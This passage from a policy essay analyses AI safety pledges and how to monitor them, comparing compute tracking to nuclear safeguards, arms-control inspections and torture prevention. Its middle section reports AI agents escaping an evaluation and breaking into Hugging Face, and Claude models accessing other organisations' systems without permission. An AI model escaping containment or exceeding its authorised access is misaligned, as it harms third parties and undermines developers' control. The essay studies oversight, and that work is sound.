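| Subjects without a pledge | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats given as examples | Mostly limited to catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |

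Internal deployment is probably the most important row. A developer may use its strongest model internally for months before any customer sees it, and some models are never sold. SB 53 covers this internal use, but the state receives a summary of the company's own assessment, and no outsider examines the model.

Contractors are harder to classify. A developer might hire another firm to test a model, produce training data or run part of an experiment. SB 53 does not treat giving that firm access to the model as a release, which is reasonable because otherwise every outside safety test would count as one. But the exception also lets several firms use a model before the public report is due.

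The size thresholds work only as long as the compute used to train a model indicates how dangerous it is. A smaller model can become more dangerous as methods improve, and a thousand copies working together may do what one copy cannot. A good reason for thresholds is that they spare universities and small firms a burden meant for a handful of very large companies.

Gaps in subject matter are the easiest to overlook, because a company can keep every promise it made and still do harm. The accord requires companies to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". For the visa applications, the model filled in a form that anyone can fill in, and a State Department official said that nobody had hacked or compromised the department's systems. Whether this broke the accord depends on how broadly one reads "access", so a company could argue that it didn't.

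In early December several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse describes them in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* as commitments to a human-centred approach to AI. A commitment this broad covers almost any subject, but it is hard to say what evidence would show that a company had broken it.

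### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to METR, an independent evaluator that investigated it. OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) discusses this finding.

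A review triggered by release would not have covered that model. The White House accord did not yet exist. SB 53 did, but it is unclear whether the break-in counted as a critical safety incident under that law. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and there are no reports of either. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that means mass casualties or enormous damage. The closest clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke such deception. A cybersecurity evaluation is arguably not such a test, so the clause might apply, but a company would have had grounds to dispute that.

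The model's status matters less under ordinary law, because a case starts from the harm rather than from whether the model was on sale. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in under California's computer-fraud statute. In November the state also sued, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. But lawsuits come after the harm, and they require an outsider who was harmed and knows it. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, there might have been no one to bring a suit.

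Companies other than OpenAI have also reported incidents. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four occasions on which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident. All of these incidents are self-reported. The number of disclosures rose during the autumn, possibly in part because companies were looking harder, just as recorded torture can rise when more investigators arrive.

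The break-in exposed a gap in coverage, but nothing so far shows that it was also a case of displacement. Showing displacement would require evidence that OpenAI used an internal model for something risky in order to avoid the scrutiny that a released model attracts.

A more ordinary explanation is that companies always build and test models before releasing them, and would do so even without pledges. Internal models have also become more useful to the companies that own them, which would increase their use with or without outside review. The account of OpenAI's conduct before the break-in, which Duball takes from *The New York Times*, suggests haste more than evasion. Staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months earlier and been ignored. Executives had pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks.

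Review may have contributed in another way. Testing for dangerous abilities is one of the main commitments in AI pledges, and these agents escaped from a test of that general kind. If pledges lead to more testing and nobody checks how safely companies test, there will be more opportunities for this sort of accident. Reviewers would miss this side effect of the pledges if they only looked for a developer with something to hide. The remedy would be to secure and inspect the tests.

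### Does the EU Act reach unreleased models?

The break-in made the dispute over whether the AI Act covers unreleased models more urgent. The argument that it does not begins with the Act's duties, which fall on providers that place a model on the EU market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market or enters service, and it exempts models that exist solely for scientific research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research or prototyping before release. An internal research model undergoing an evaluation seems to fit these exemptions closely, and some lawyers argue that the law therefore does not cover such testing, as The Next Web reported in October.

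Andrš disagrees, arguing that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. The text of the Act partly supports this view. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, lifts the duties for a provider's use of its own model only where that use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial product would be hard to fit within these conditions. The Act also treats a company's own use of an AI system within the EU as putting it into service, and its exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

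Each argument has a weak point when applied to the break-in. Hugging Face's systems were real, but OpenAI had not planned a real-world test. Much of a US company's internal use happens outside the EU. The exemption looks strongest for a model that staff only experiment on, and much weaker for one they use daily to build products. The label "internal-only research model" does not show which kind OpenAI's model was.

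Andrš points out that whether the Act applies to internal deployment is especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems autonomously create new versions of themselves, because this often happens through such deployment. If the Act does not apply, the EU's reviewers would see the resulting product but not the process that made it.

The Commission has not decided whether the Act applies to this conduct. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Opening an investigation would suggest that officials think the Act could apply to at least some of the conduct, but it would not settle the question. A fined company could also challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

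### Have reviews changed what developers do?

The most direct study of compliance covers an earlier set of promises that companies began making to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, using what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. On securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

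Companies did worst on a promise whose fulfilment outsiders can hardly see. Displacement could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary discretion, because a company with excellent security has good reasons not to publish the details. A score based on public disclosures cannot distinguish the two. The study also does not compare companies before and after they signed, or signatories with similar companies that did not sign, so it cannot show that the promises caused the good conduct it found.

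When a duty starts with the release of a frontier model, the developer often has the first say on whether it has released one, so much can depend on how it labels the model or the release. In spring 2025, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public some weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, explaining that it was not a frontier model. Both descriptions may have been accurate.

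The clearest response to SB 53 has been paperwork. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework shortly before the statute took effect, and said that responsible developers already followed the practices the law requires. If so, SB 53 did little to make those developers start, just as a treaty does little to change members who would have behaved well anyway. It may still do some good by stopping companies from quietly dropping those practices.

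The evidence that reviews have changed developers' underlying conduct is thin, and there is no good evidence that they have displaced misconduct. This is partly because outsiders lack access. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers can meaningfully see whether companies keep their own safety commitments. These groups want binding rules, which gives them an interest in making this complaint, but the compliance study ran into the same obstacle.

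The auditors due by 31 December could begin to change this if, before the new standards apply, they record how much of each company's riskiest work uses unreleased models. Without that baseline, reviewers could not tell whether the accord had caused a later increase in such work.

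## Monitoring inputs, from nuclear material to AI chips

In the two-area model, checking an input that both areas need prevented more misconduct than watching one area closely. This assumes that the actor cannot replace the input. If the actor finds another way to commit violations in area 2, the chance of detection there stays at 0.1 instead of rising to 0.6. Total violations are then 5.67 instead of 4, so the input check prevents no more misconduct than the narrow review did.

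Election fraud is hard to detect by monitoring inputs. Most fraud costs money, but an audit of a ruling party's accounts could miss it, because the party can reward its helpers with government jobs instead of cash and most of its spending is legitimate anyway. Input monitoring works much better for nuclear weapons. Nobody can build one without plutonium or a suitable form of uranium, few plants can produce either, and the civilian uses are limited enough for inspectors to follow.

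Large AI models need electricity, data, algorithms, specialist staff and chips. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for the computing that chips do, because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a leading developer needs many thousands of them. Electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up so little space that looking for them would be very intrusive. Specialist staff are hard to replace, but less so as AI takes over more of their work.

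### Balancing the books on nuclear material

The IAEA's basic method is accountancy. A state declares its nuclear material, and plant operators record what enters and leaves a defined area. At the end of a period, usually a year according to the think tank FDD (2017), the operators measure the material in that area. Inspectors check the records and make their own measurements, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. They also use seals and cameras to confirm that nobody has moved material between visits.

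The books balance if the material that should be there matches the material that is. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the equation:

*MUF* = (*PB* + *X* − *Y*) − *PE*

*PB* is the stock at the start of the period, *X* is what came in, *Y* is what went out, and *PE* is the stock at the end. *MUF* is the material unaccounted for. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg. According to its records, it should have 550 kg. If the operators find only 546 kg, the *MUF* is 4 kg, and someone has to explain the difference.

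The explanation for *MUF* depends on the form of the material. If it consists of separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, people can count them, so *MUF* should be zero. Any other figure points to a problem, though it may only be a clerical error. Powders and liquids are harder to account for because every measurement is slightly wrong and some material sticks to the pipes. A plant that handles 2,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could have a *MUF* of 20 kg even if none was diverted.

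The IAEA judges how much that matters against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This threshold is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. The honest error in the example is two and a half times the plutonium threshold. Accountancy alone could not rule out a diversion large enough for a bomb at such a plant, which is one reason for the seals and cameras.

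The thresholds also determine how much inspection the IAEA has to do. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that inspectors should visit often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that Moore considers chronically too small. A paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center recounts an argument for cutting the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures by a factor of about eight. Thresholds like these partly reflect how much inspection member states will pay for, even though they look purely technical.

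The system also has deliberate gaps. Full accountancy does not start at the mine, although states that have accepted an additional agreement must provide information about their mines. Under an arrangement described in the IAEA's glossary, a state can withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as powering submarines. More seriously, balanced accounts can show that what a state declared is correct, but not that it declared everything, as Iraq's undeclared programme demonstrated.

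### Watching the factory gate

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and would keep assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, so satellite images could not show which missile was leaving the plant.

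American inspectors therefore moved to Votkinsk and watched the gate around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. The treaty gave both sides this right for thirteen years. Inspectors could weigh any vehicle leaving the site that was large enough to carry a relevant missile, and in some cases X-ray it, but they could not enter the plant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement as a precedent for watching chip factories.

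This arrangement let the hosts keep their production methods secret. The inspectors did not need to understand those methods, because any missile leaving the plant needed a vehicle larger than a van. But the arrangement still depended on cooperation. In March 1990, during a dispute about the X-ray scanner, Soviet officials moved missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans image them. The inspectors could protest but could not stop the trucks, and diplomats had to resolve the matter.

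A gate check also cannot detect a second factory. That mattered less for missiles because a new plant would take years to build and satellites might well spot it. Leading-edge chip factories are similarly hard to hide, but a chip fits in a bag, and Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors cannot easily tell what a chip does by looking at it. Monitors would therefore have to track each chip after it left the factory.

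### The first hours of custody

Torture requires no special material, but the torturer needs control over a person and time when nobody else is watching. Custody rules are meant to limit both. A detention register records when police arrested someone, who is responsible for the detainee, and every transfer and release. If officials keep it properly, they can account for each detainee at every hour, much as a nuclear plant accounts for its plutonium. Early access to a lawyer brings in an outsider during the first hours, when the police may be most eager for a confession.

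The most thorough evidence on these controls is in *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016) by Richard Carver and Lisa Handley, which the Association for the Prevention of Torture commissioned. They studied 16 countries over about thirty years, including Argentina, Georgia, India, Norway, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Researchers recorded some sixty preventive measures in each country, covering detention procedures, prosecution of torturers, monitoring of places of detention, and complaints bodies. They noted separately whether the law required each measure and whether officials applied it. Carver and Handley scored the torture in each country by how frequent, widespread and severe it was, then tested statistically which measures were associated with lower scores.

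Detention procedures had the strongest association with less torture, followed by prosecution and then monitoring. Complaints bodies had no measurable effect. The most valuable detention practice was keeping people out of unofficial places of detention. Telling families about an arrest, giving detainees prompt access to lawyers and doctors, and bringing them quickly before a judge also helped. Officials' actual practice mattered much more than the law, and often differed greatly from it.

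A country that starts letting lawyers into police stations is often changing in other ways too, such as becoming a democracy, and those changes may explain part of the improvement. Sixteen countries are also too few to separate the effects of sixty measures cleanly, and the torture scores rest on reports, which miss cases. Still, the ranking of the measures is plausible, because a lawyer who arrives in the first hour removes the opportunity for torture, while a complaints body can act only after the harm, and only if the victim dares to complain.

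Unofficial detention matters because it can replace the input being monitored, which is registered custody. A register works only if it covers all custody. If police can hold someone in an unmarked building, or question them in a car for six hours before recording the arrest, they can keep that custody out of reviewers' sight.

### Counting chips and finding them

A system for tracking compute would borrow from all these precedents. It would count chips at manufacture, track where they are, account for what they do, and search for undeclared sites.

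Counting is the most promising step because so few companies can make the chips. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and that no alternative operates at a comparable scale. It proposes tracking every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility. China's growing domestic industry complicates this because a complete count would need inspectors there too.

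Each chip would then need an entry in a register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a register to nuclear material accountancy, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how similar the two could be. Countries would inventory their larger clusters within 120 days to establish the opening stock. They would announce each transfer at least 14 days in advance and update the register at least every 90 days. A broken chip would still count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Since chips are separate items, the register should match a physical count exactly.

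Someone then has to confirm that the chips are at their registered locations. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten ways to check on exported chips, all of which they think regulators could introduce within about a year. They rate the effectiveness of tracing paperwork as low, because people can forge documents, and that of video inspections as medium. They rate on-site inspections highly, but these are expensive and so would suit only the riskiest exports.

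In a cheaper method that they also rate highly, a trusted server sends a chip a challenge and times the reply. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. This does not help while the chip is in a crate or a warehouse, and nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. It also relies on each chip's digital key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

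Even an on-site count can fail. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme, as Avellar and Grunewald recount it, included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China. IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material instead of trusting the label on the container. For chips, the equivalent is to check that the servers run, which Avellar and Grunewald recommend.

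The US agency responsible, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has too little money and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not be enough. They would rely more on exporters and accredited private auditors. That would bring in more inspectors, but exporters earn money from the sales they would be checking.

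### Accounting for what the chips do

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is computing. Baker and colleagues describe four routes to a violation. Two involve false or non-compliant reports of declared uses, and the other two involve undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

To check known data centres for undeclared work, reviewers estimate how much computing the chips did and subtract the declared work, as in nuclear material accounting. But computing has to be measured, with some error, like plutonium in solution, rather than counted like fuel assemblies. Suppose reviewers can account for 95 per cent of the work in a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The remaining 5 per cent is equivalent to the work of 5,000 chips. Running at half their maximum speed for a year, those chips could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the size of training run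 that SB 53 covers.

One group of methods relies on the chips themselves. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could keep a signed record of the chip's work. Another feature, Confidential Computing, would let reviewers run agreed tests on a model without seeing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this in a pilot with Anthropic.

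These on-chip methods are not ready for use against a determined government. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the sale, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Far more chips than that are now in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also reports that on-chip meters for counting operations have no working prototypes.

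Off-chip methods use separate devices that both sides can examine. Network taps would record samples of the data passing between chips, while sensors would measure the chips' power use or heat. Reviewers could also rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on a small cluster that both sides trust, to check whether the results roughly match.

Much of this is not ready either. The most revealing network taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. Nobody can yet fully work out what a chip did from power readings, and precise monitoring might need a sensor for each of several million chips. Baker and colleagues think off-chip methods would suit rules that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing, but even a small fraction might be too much in the example above.

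Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that physical inspections could begin immediately, while most technical methods needed years of research. The draft treaty therefore starts with inspectors who have continuous access to data centres. If they cannot establish that chips are doing only permitted work, the owner must switch the chips off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. AI developers may object more strongly than plant operators, because a data centre, unlike a power plant, contains files that a visitor could copy and use to start a rival company.

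### How the thresholds would work

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their proposed treaty goes well beyond any existing pledge, but its unusually specific numbers show how limits on chips and limits on training fit together.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties and a hundredth of California's. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so this rule would affect few hobbyists.

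An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a standard number format. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, so assume half of that. The cluster then performs

16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second

An undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size would need 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, to reach 10²² FLOP, and a hundred times as long, roughly four years, to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues give about one week and two years because they assume a less precise number format, in which the chip works twice as fast. Either way, someone with such a cluster could easily reach the monitoring threshold but would need years to reach the ban.

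The table applies the same assumptions to larger clusters, and the last column gives Scher and colleagues' view on whether governments could find such a site.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Could governments find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 400 years | Very difficult |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 6 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2 days | 8 months | Probably |
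| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days | Easily |

Training a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP within a few months would take tens of thousands of chips, and governments would probably find the site even if the developer tried to hide it. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would be harder to monitor, because a cluster of 1,000 chips could pass it in just over three weeks and might escape notice. Monitoring a low threshold therefore depends on counting chips from the factory onwards, since searching for buildings cannot be relied on to find such small clusters.

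Several small clusters can also share a training run over the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a chip register is especially effective against this, because a scattered cluster is less efficient and needs more chips in total. A party that tried it would have to keep more chips unregistered. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres partly for this reason.

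*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects that a violator with a small secret cluster would do forbidden research there, then train the resulting model on its large declared cluster, which is monitored. Reviewers who examined the training code on the declared cluster might notice unfamiliar methods. The main attraction of input monitoring is that a violator's need for a shared input, in this case chips, can expose misconduct that began elsewhere.

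### Smuggling, rental and existing stocks

US export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and they are the largest test so far of controlling AI through its inputs. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many chips got through anyway. The cases in indictments and press investigations added up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised the estimate to about 530,000. A second estimate, based on sales by dealers inside China, was about 700,000.

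Epoch AI combined the two into a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of that uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is discovered, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 per cent. The estimated volume roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025, probably in part because of tighter controls on legal sales.

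In one of the largest cases, the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia located about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. With no opening stock and no recorded departures, *MUF* is about 50,000 chips, though it should be zero for items that can be counted individually. This gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI's calculation allows that none did.

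Two countries' trade records can also disagree. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling on the scale that Epoch AI estimates, although trade statistics often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

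Prosecutions continued through 2026. In August, Taiwan charged nine people over the alleged illegal sale of 130 advanced servers, including an Nvidia manager whom prosecutors described as the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). In October, US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business, alleging that more than $300 million of equipment had gone to China through Malaysia and Singapore. According to *5G CATS* (2026), which discusses the California case, the export controls govern sales but do not verify where the chips end up. Investigators had to reconstruct the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later.

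The US government has responded by widening the controls. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that shipments of advanced chips to five countries will now need licences, with an exception for companies with US headquarters. The exception could be a weak point. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Whether such companies qualify for the exception would depend on how the rule treats ownership.

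A buyer may not need to own chips. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in other countries, subject to some restrictions on the user and the use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 are available for rent, more than ten times Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling. Legal renting is not misconduct, but it shows how easily a user can get access to chips without owning them. Even if a register of owners recorded the correct location of every rented chip, it would not identify the person using it.

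Rental is easier to monitor than smuggling because cloud companies track how much computing each account uses in order to bill for it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, which they rate as moderately effective. Such audits would require treating cloud companies as part of the supply chain, which current export rules mostly do not do.

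Existing chips pose a different problem because monitoring at the factory cannot cover chips that have already left it. This gap will remain even though new production will soon dwarf the existing stock. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's TPUs alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents, about three times the central estimate for all AI chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025.

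Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. One per cent of the chips in Epoch AI's central estimate is 6,600 H100-equivalents. Anyone able to assemble that many in one place could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half days. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that governments may stockpile chips if they expect a ban, and may refuse to open military data centres to foreign inspectors. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so counting the chips is feasible for now.

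### Cheaper capability and the running of models

A kilogram of plutonium is about as useful to a bomb-maker this year as it was last year, but the same amount of compute produces a better model each year because developers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three a year. They also point to sudden jumps such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which on its own reduced the compute needed about sevenfold.

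At that rate, a threshold has to fall by two-thirds each year to keep covering the same abilities. After three years, 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s that now takes four years to train a forbidden model would take less than two months, so the permitted cluster would have to shrink to less than one chip. Reviewers would then have to inspect home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

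Scher and colleagues conclude that governments would also have to restrict research into better methods. Baker and colleagues expect that no fixed limit can hold indefinitely. They see monitoring as a way to watch the most advanced models while society prepares defences, before the same abilities become cheap enough for everyone. This seems the more realistic aim for AI pledges. It would also let the threshold rise with the most advanced models, whose clusters are easiest to find.

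Chips are used for inference, which means running a trained model, as well as for training. A developer can often get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies, and neither adds to the training total. A rule that limits only training therefore leaves detection high for training and low for inference, and a developer can shift from one to the other without hiding anything.

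The boundary between training and inference is also blurred. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to the results. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which look like ordinary inference. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting the speed of the connections between chips, since conventional training moves much more data between them than inference does. This would make large training runs impractical without stopping a company from serving its customers, but it would not prevent harmful uses of existing models.

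Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to verify that nobody is using an existing model for dangerous work than that nobody is training a new one. They thought the problem was manageable because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much. That assumption is out of date, since leading developers now rely on models for a growing share of their research. Monitoring this kind of use would mean looking at what the models are doing, which intrudes more on customers and trade secrets than counting chips does.

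### What a chip count cannot show

Chip counts are most useful for rules about the scale of AI development, such as a promise not to train a model above a certain size, and much less useful for promises about safety. Baker and colleagues note that even if reviewers could prove that a model used fewer than a certain number of operations, someone would still have to show that the number was related to the harm.

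Many broken safety pledges would be omissions, which require no inputs. A developer that skips a safety test uses slightly less compute than one that runs it. Ignoring a warning from staff or failing to secure a test environment also requires no extra compute. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's chips were hidden or unregistered when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so even a perfect chip register would not have revealed the break-in. It also would not have revealed that one of Anthropic's models was submitting visa applications, which takes negligible compute.

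Compute accounting could still help with internal deployment, the largest gap in current reviews, because unreleased models need chips too. If developers declared how much of their computing went to internal models, and auditors checked this against the total for each data centre, reviewers would have the baseline they now lack. A sharp rise in internal use after a new pledge took effect would be worth questioning, though most explanations would be innocent.

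It would be easier to monitor the AI chips of the large American developers than those of rival governments. The developers' main data centres are publicly known, and their purchases and cloud bills leave records that an auditor with access could examine. Reviewers could therefore spend less effort searching for hidden sites and more on checking whether a company had classified its computing honestly. A developer could describe the same work as research, testing or product development, and auditors could not tell from power readings which description was right. They would need to see internal records and talk to the people who ran the jobs.

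## Broad mandates and checklists

Whether auditors can see those internal records depends on what their mandate lets them examine. A checklist mandate covers only listed acts, items or sites, so misconduct can move to anything missing from the list. A broad mandate covers whatever serves a stated purpose or causes a stated harm, including things that nobody thought to list. Several broad mandates have still failed because the reviewers' powers were much narrower than their mandate.

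The two-area model shows why broad coverage and detection both matter. Suppose a checklist leaves out area 2. Harmful acts there break no pledge, so the actor faces no penalty even if somebody discovers them. With detection in area 1 at 0.6, the actor commits 6 harmful acts, all in area 2. A broad mandate makes those acts violations, but if the chance of detecting one is only 0.1, the total falls only to 5.67. If that chance rises to 0.3, the total falls to 5. Under the checklist, the same rise in detection would have changed nothing.

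### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Before 1991, the IAEA had a broad mandate to apply safeguards (checks on nuclear material) in Iraq. Its right and duty to do so covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, including material that Iraq should have declared but had not. But its ability to look for undeclared material was limited, for reasons that IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) describes as "practical, rather than legal".

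Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) explain in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* that, on routine visits, IAEA inspectors could go only to "strategic points", agreed between the agency and the state, inside declared facilities. At the Tuwaitha research centre, Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. In other buildings there, which inspectors never visited, Iraqi scientists separated plutonium and operated equipment for enriching uranium. Iraq put larger plants at undeclared sites around the country. The IAEA uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave it much greater powers in Iraq.

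Some of the work did not have to be reported at the time. A state had to tell the IAEA about a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could almost finish building an enrichment plant before reporting it. Workshops that made parts for enrichment machines handled no nuclear material, so the reporting rules did not cover them. Negotiators had accepted such gaps in the early 1970s to keep the system affordable and to concentrate on the most important material.

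Iraq's handling of uranium concentrate, an early product of uranium ore, looks very much like displacement. Iraq declared the concentrate it imported from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse it. It produced more than 100 tons of its own for the secret programme, and did not have to report this concentrate because it was not yet pure enough. This suggests that inspections influenced which material Iraq used, though it doesn't show how much of the programme would have existed without them.

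### What the Additional Protocol added

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement for states. A state that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste. It must also report related research, the manufacture and export of certain sensitive equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can enter any of those buildings at short notice, so under these rules they could have asked to see the buildings next to the ones they inspected at Tuwaitha.

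The Protocol also lets inspectors take environmental samples beyond the places they already visit. They wipe a surface, and a laboratory analyses the dust, sometimes particle by particle, for traces of nuclear work. Inspectors had already used this method in 1992 in North Korea, where the government said it had separated plutonium only once, and less than 100 grams of it. Samples from the plant showed that it had done so several times.

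Samples and wider declarations are most useful together. The IAEA Bulletin (1999) explains that nuclear programmes need particular equipment and buildings, use material in predictable ways and leave traces. Inspectors can therefore ask whether a state's account makes sense as a whole. Previously, they mostly assumed that the account was complete and checked the items in it.

The Protocol still has large gaps, partly because it has checklists of its own. Its lists of reportable equipment leave out dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and items for turning nuclear material into a bomb. States report exports of listed equipment but not imports, and nobody systematically verifies the reports. Away from declared sites, inspectors can ask for access only when they have a question or notice an inconsistency, so they cannot ask to visit a hidden plant that has raised neither.

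States can also decline the Protocol. By March 2009, 85 states without nuclear weapons had adopted it. Rosenthal and colleagues list six treaty members that had more than one nuclear facility but had not adopted it, including Iran, Egypt and Brazil. Few states refused, but they included some of the countries where wider access would have been most informative.

### A ban by purpose, inspections by list

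The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two kinds of mandate. Its broad ban treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons or law enforcement, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development*, the aim was to cover unknown and future chemicals as well as known ones.

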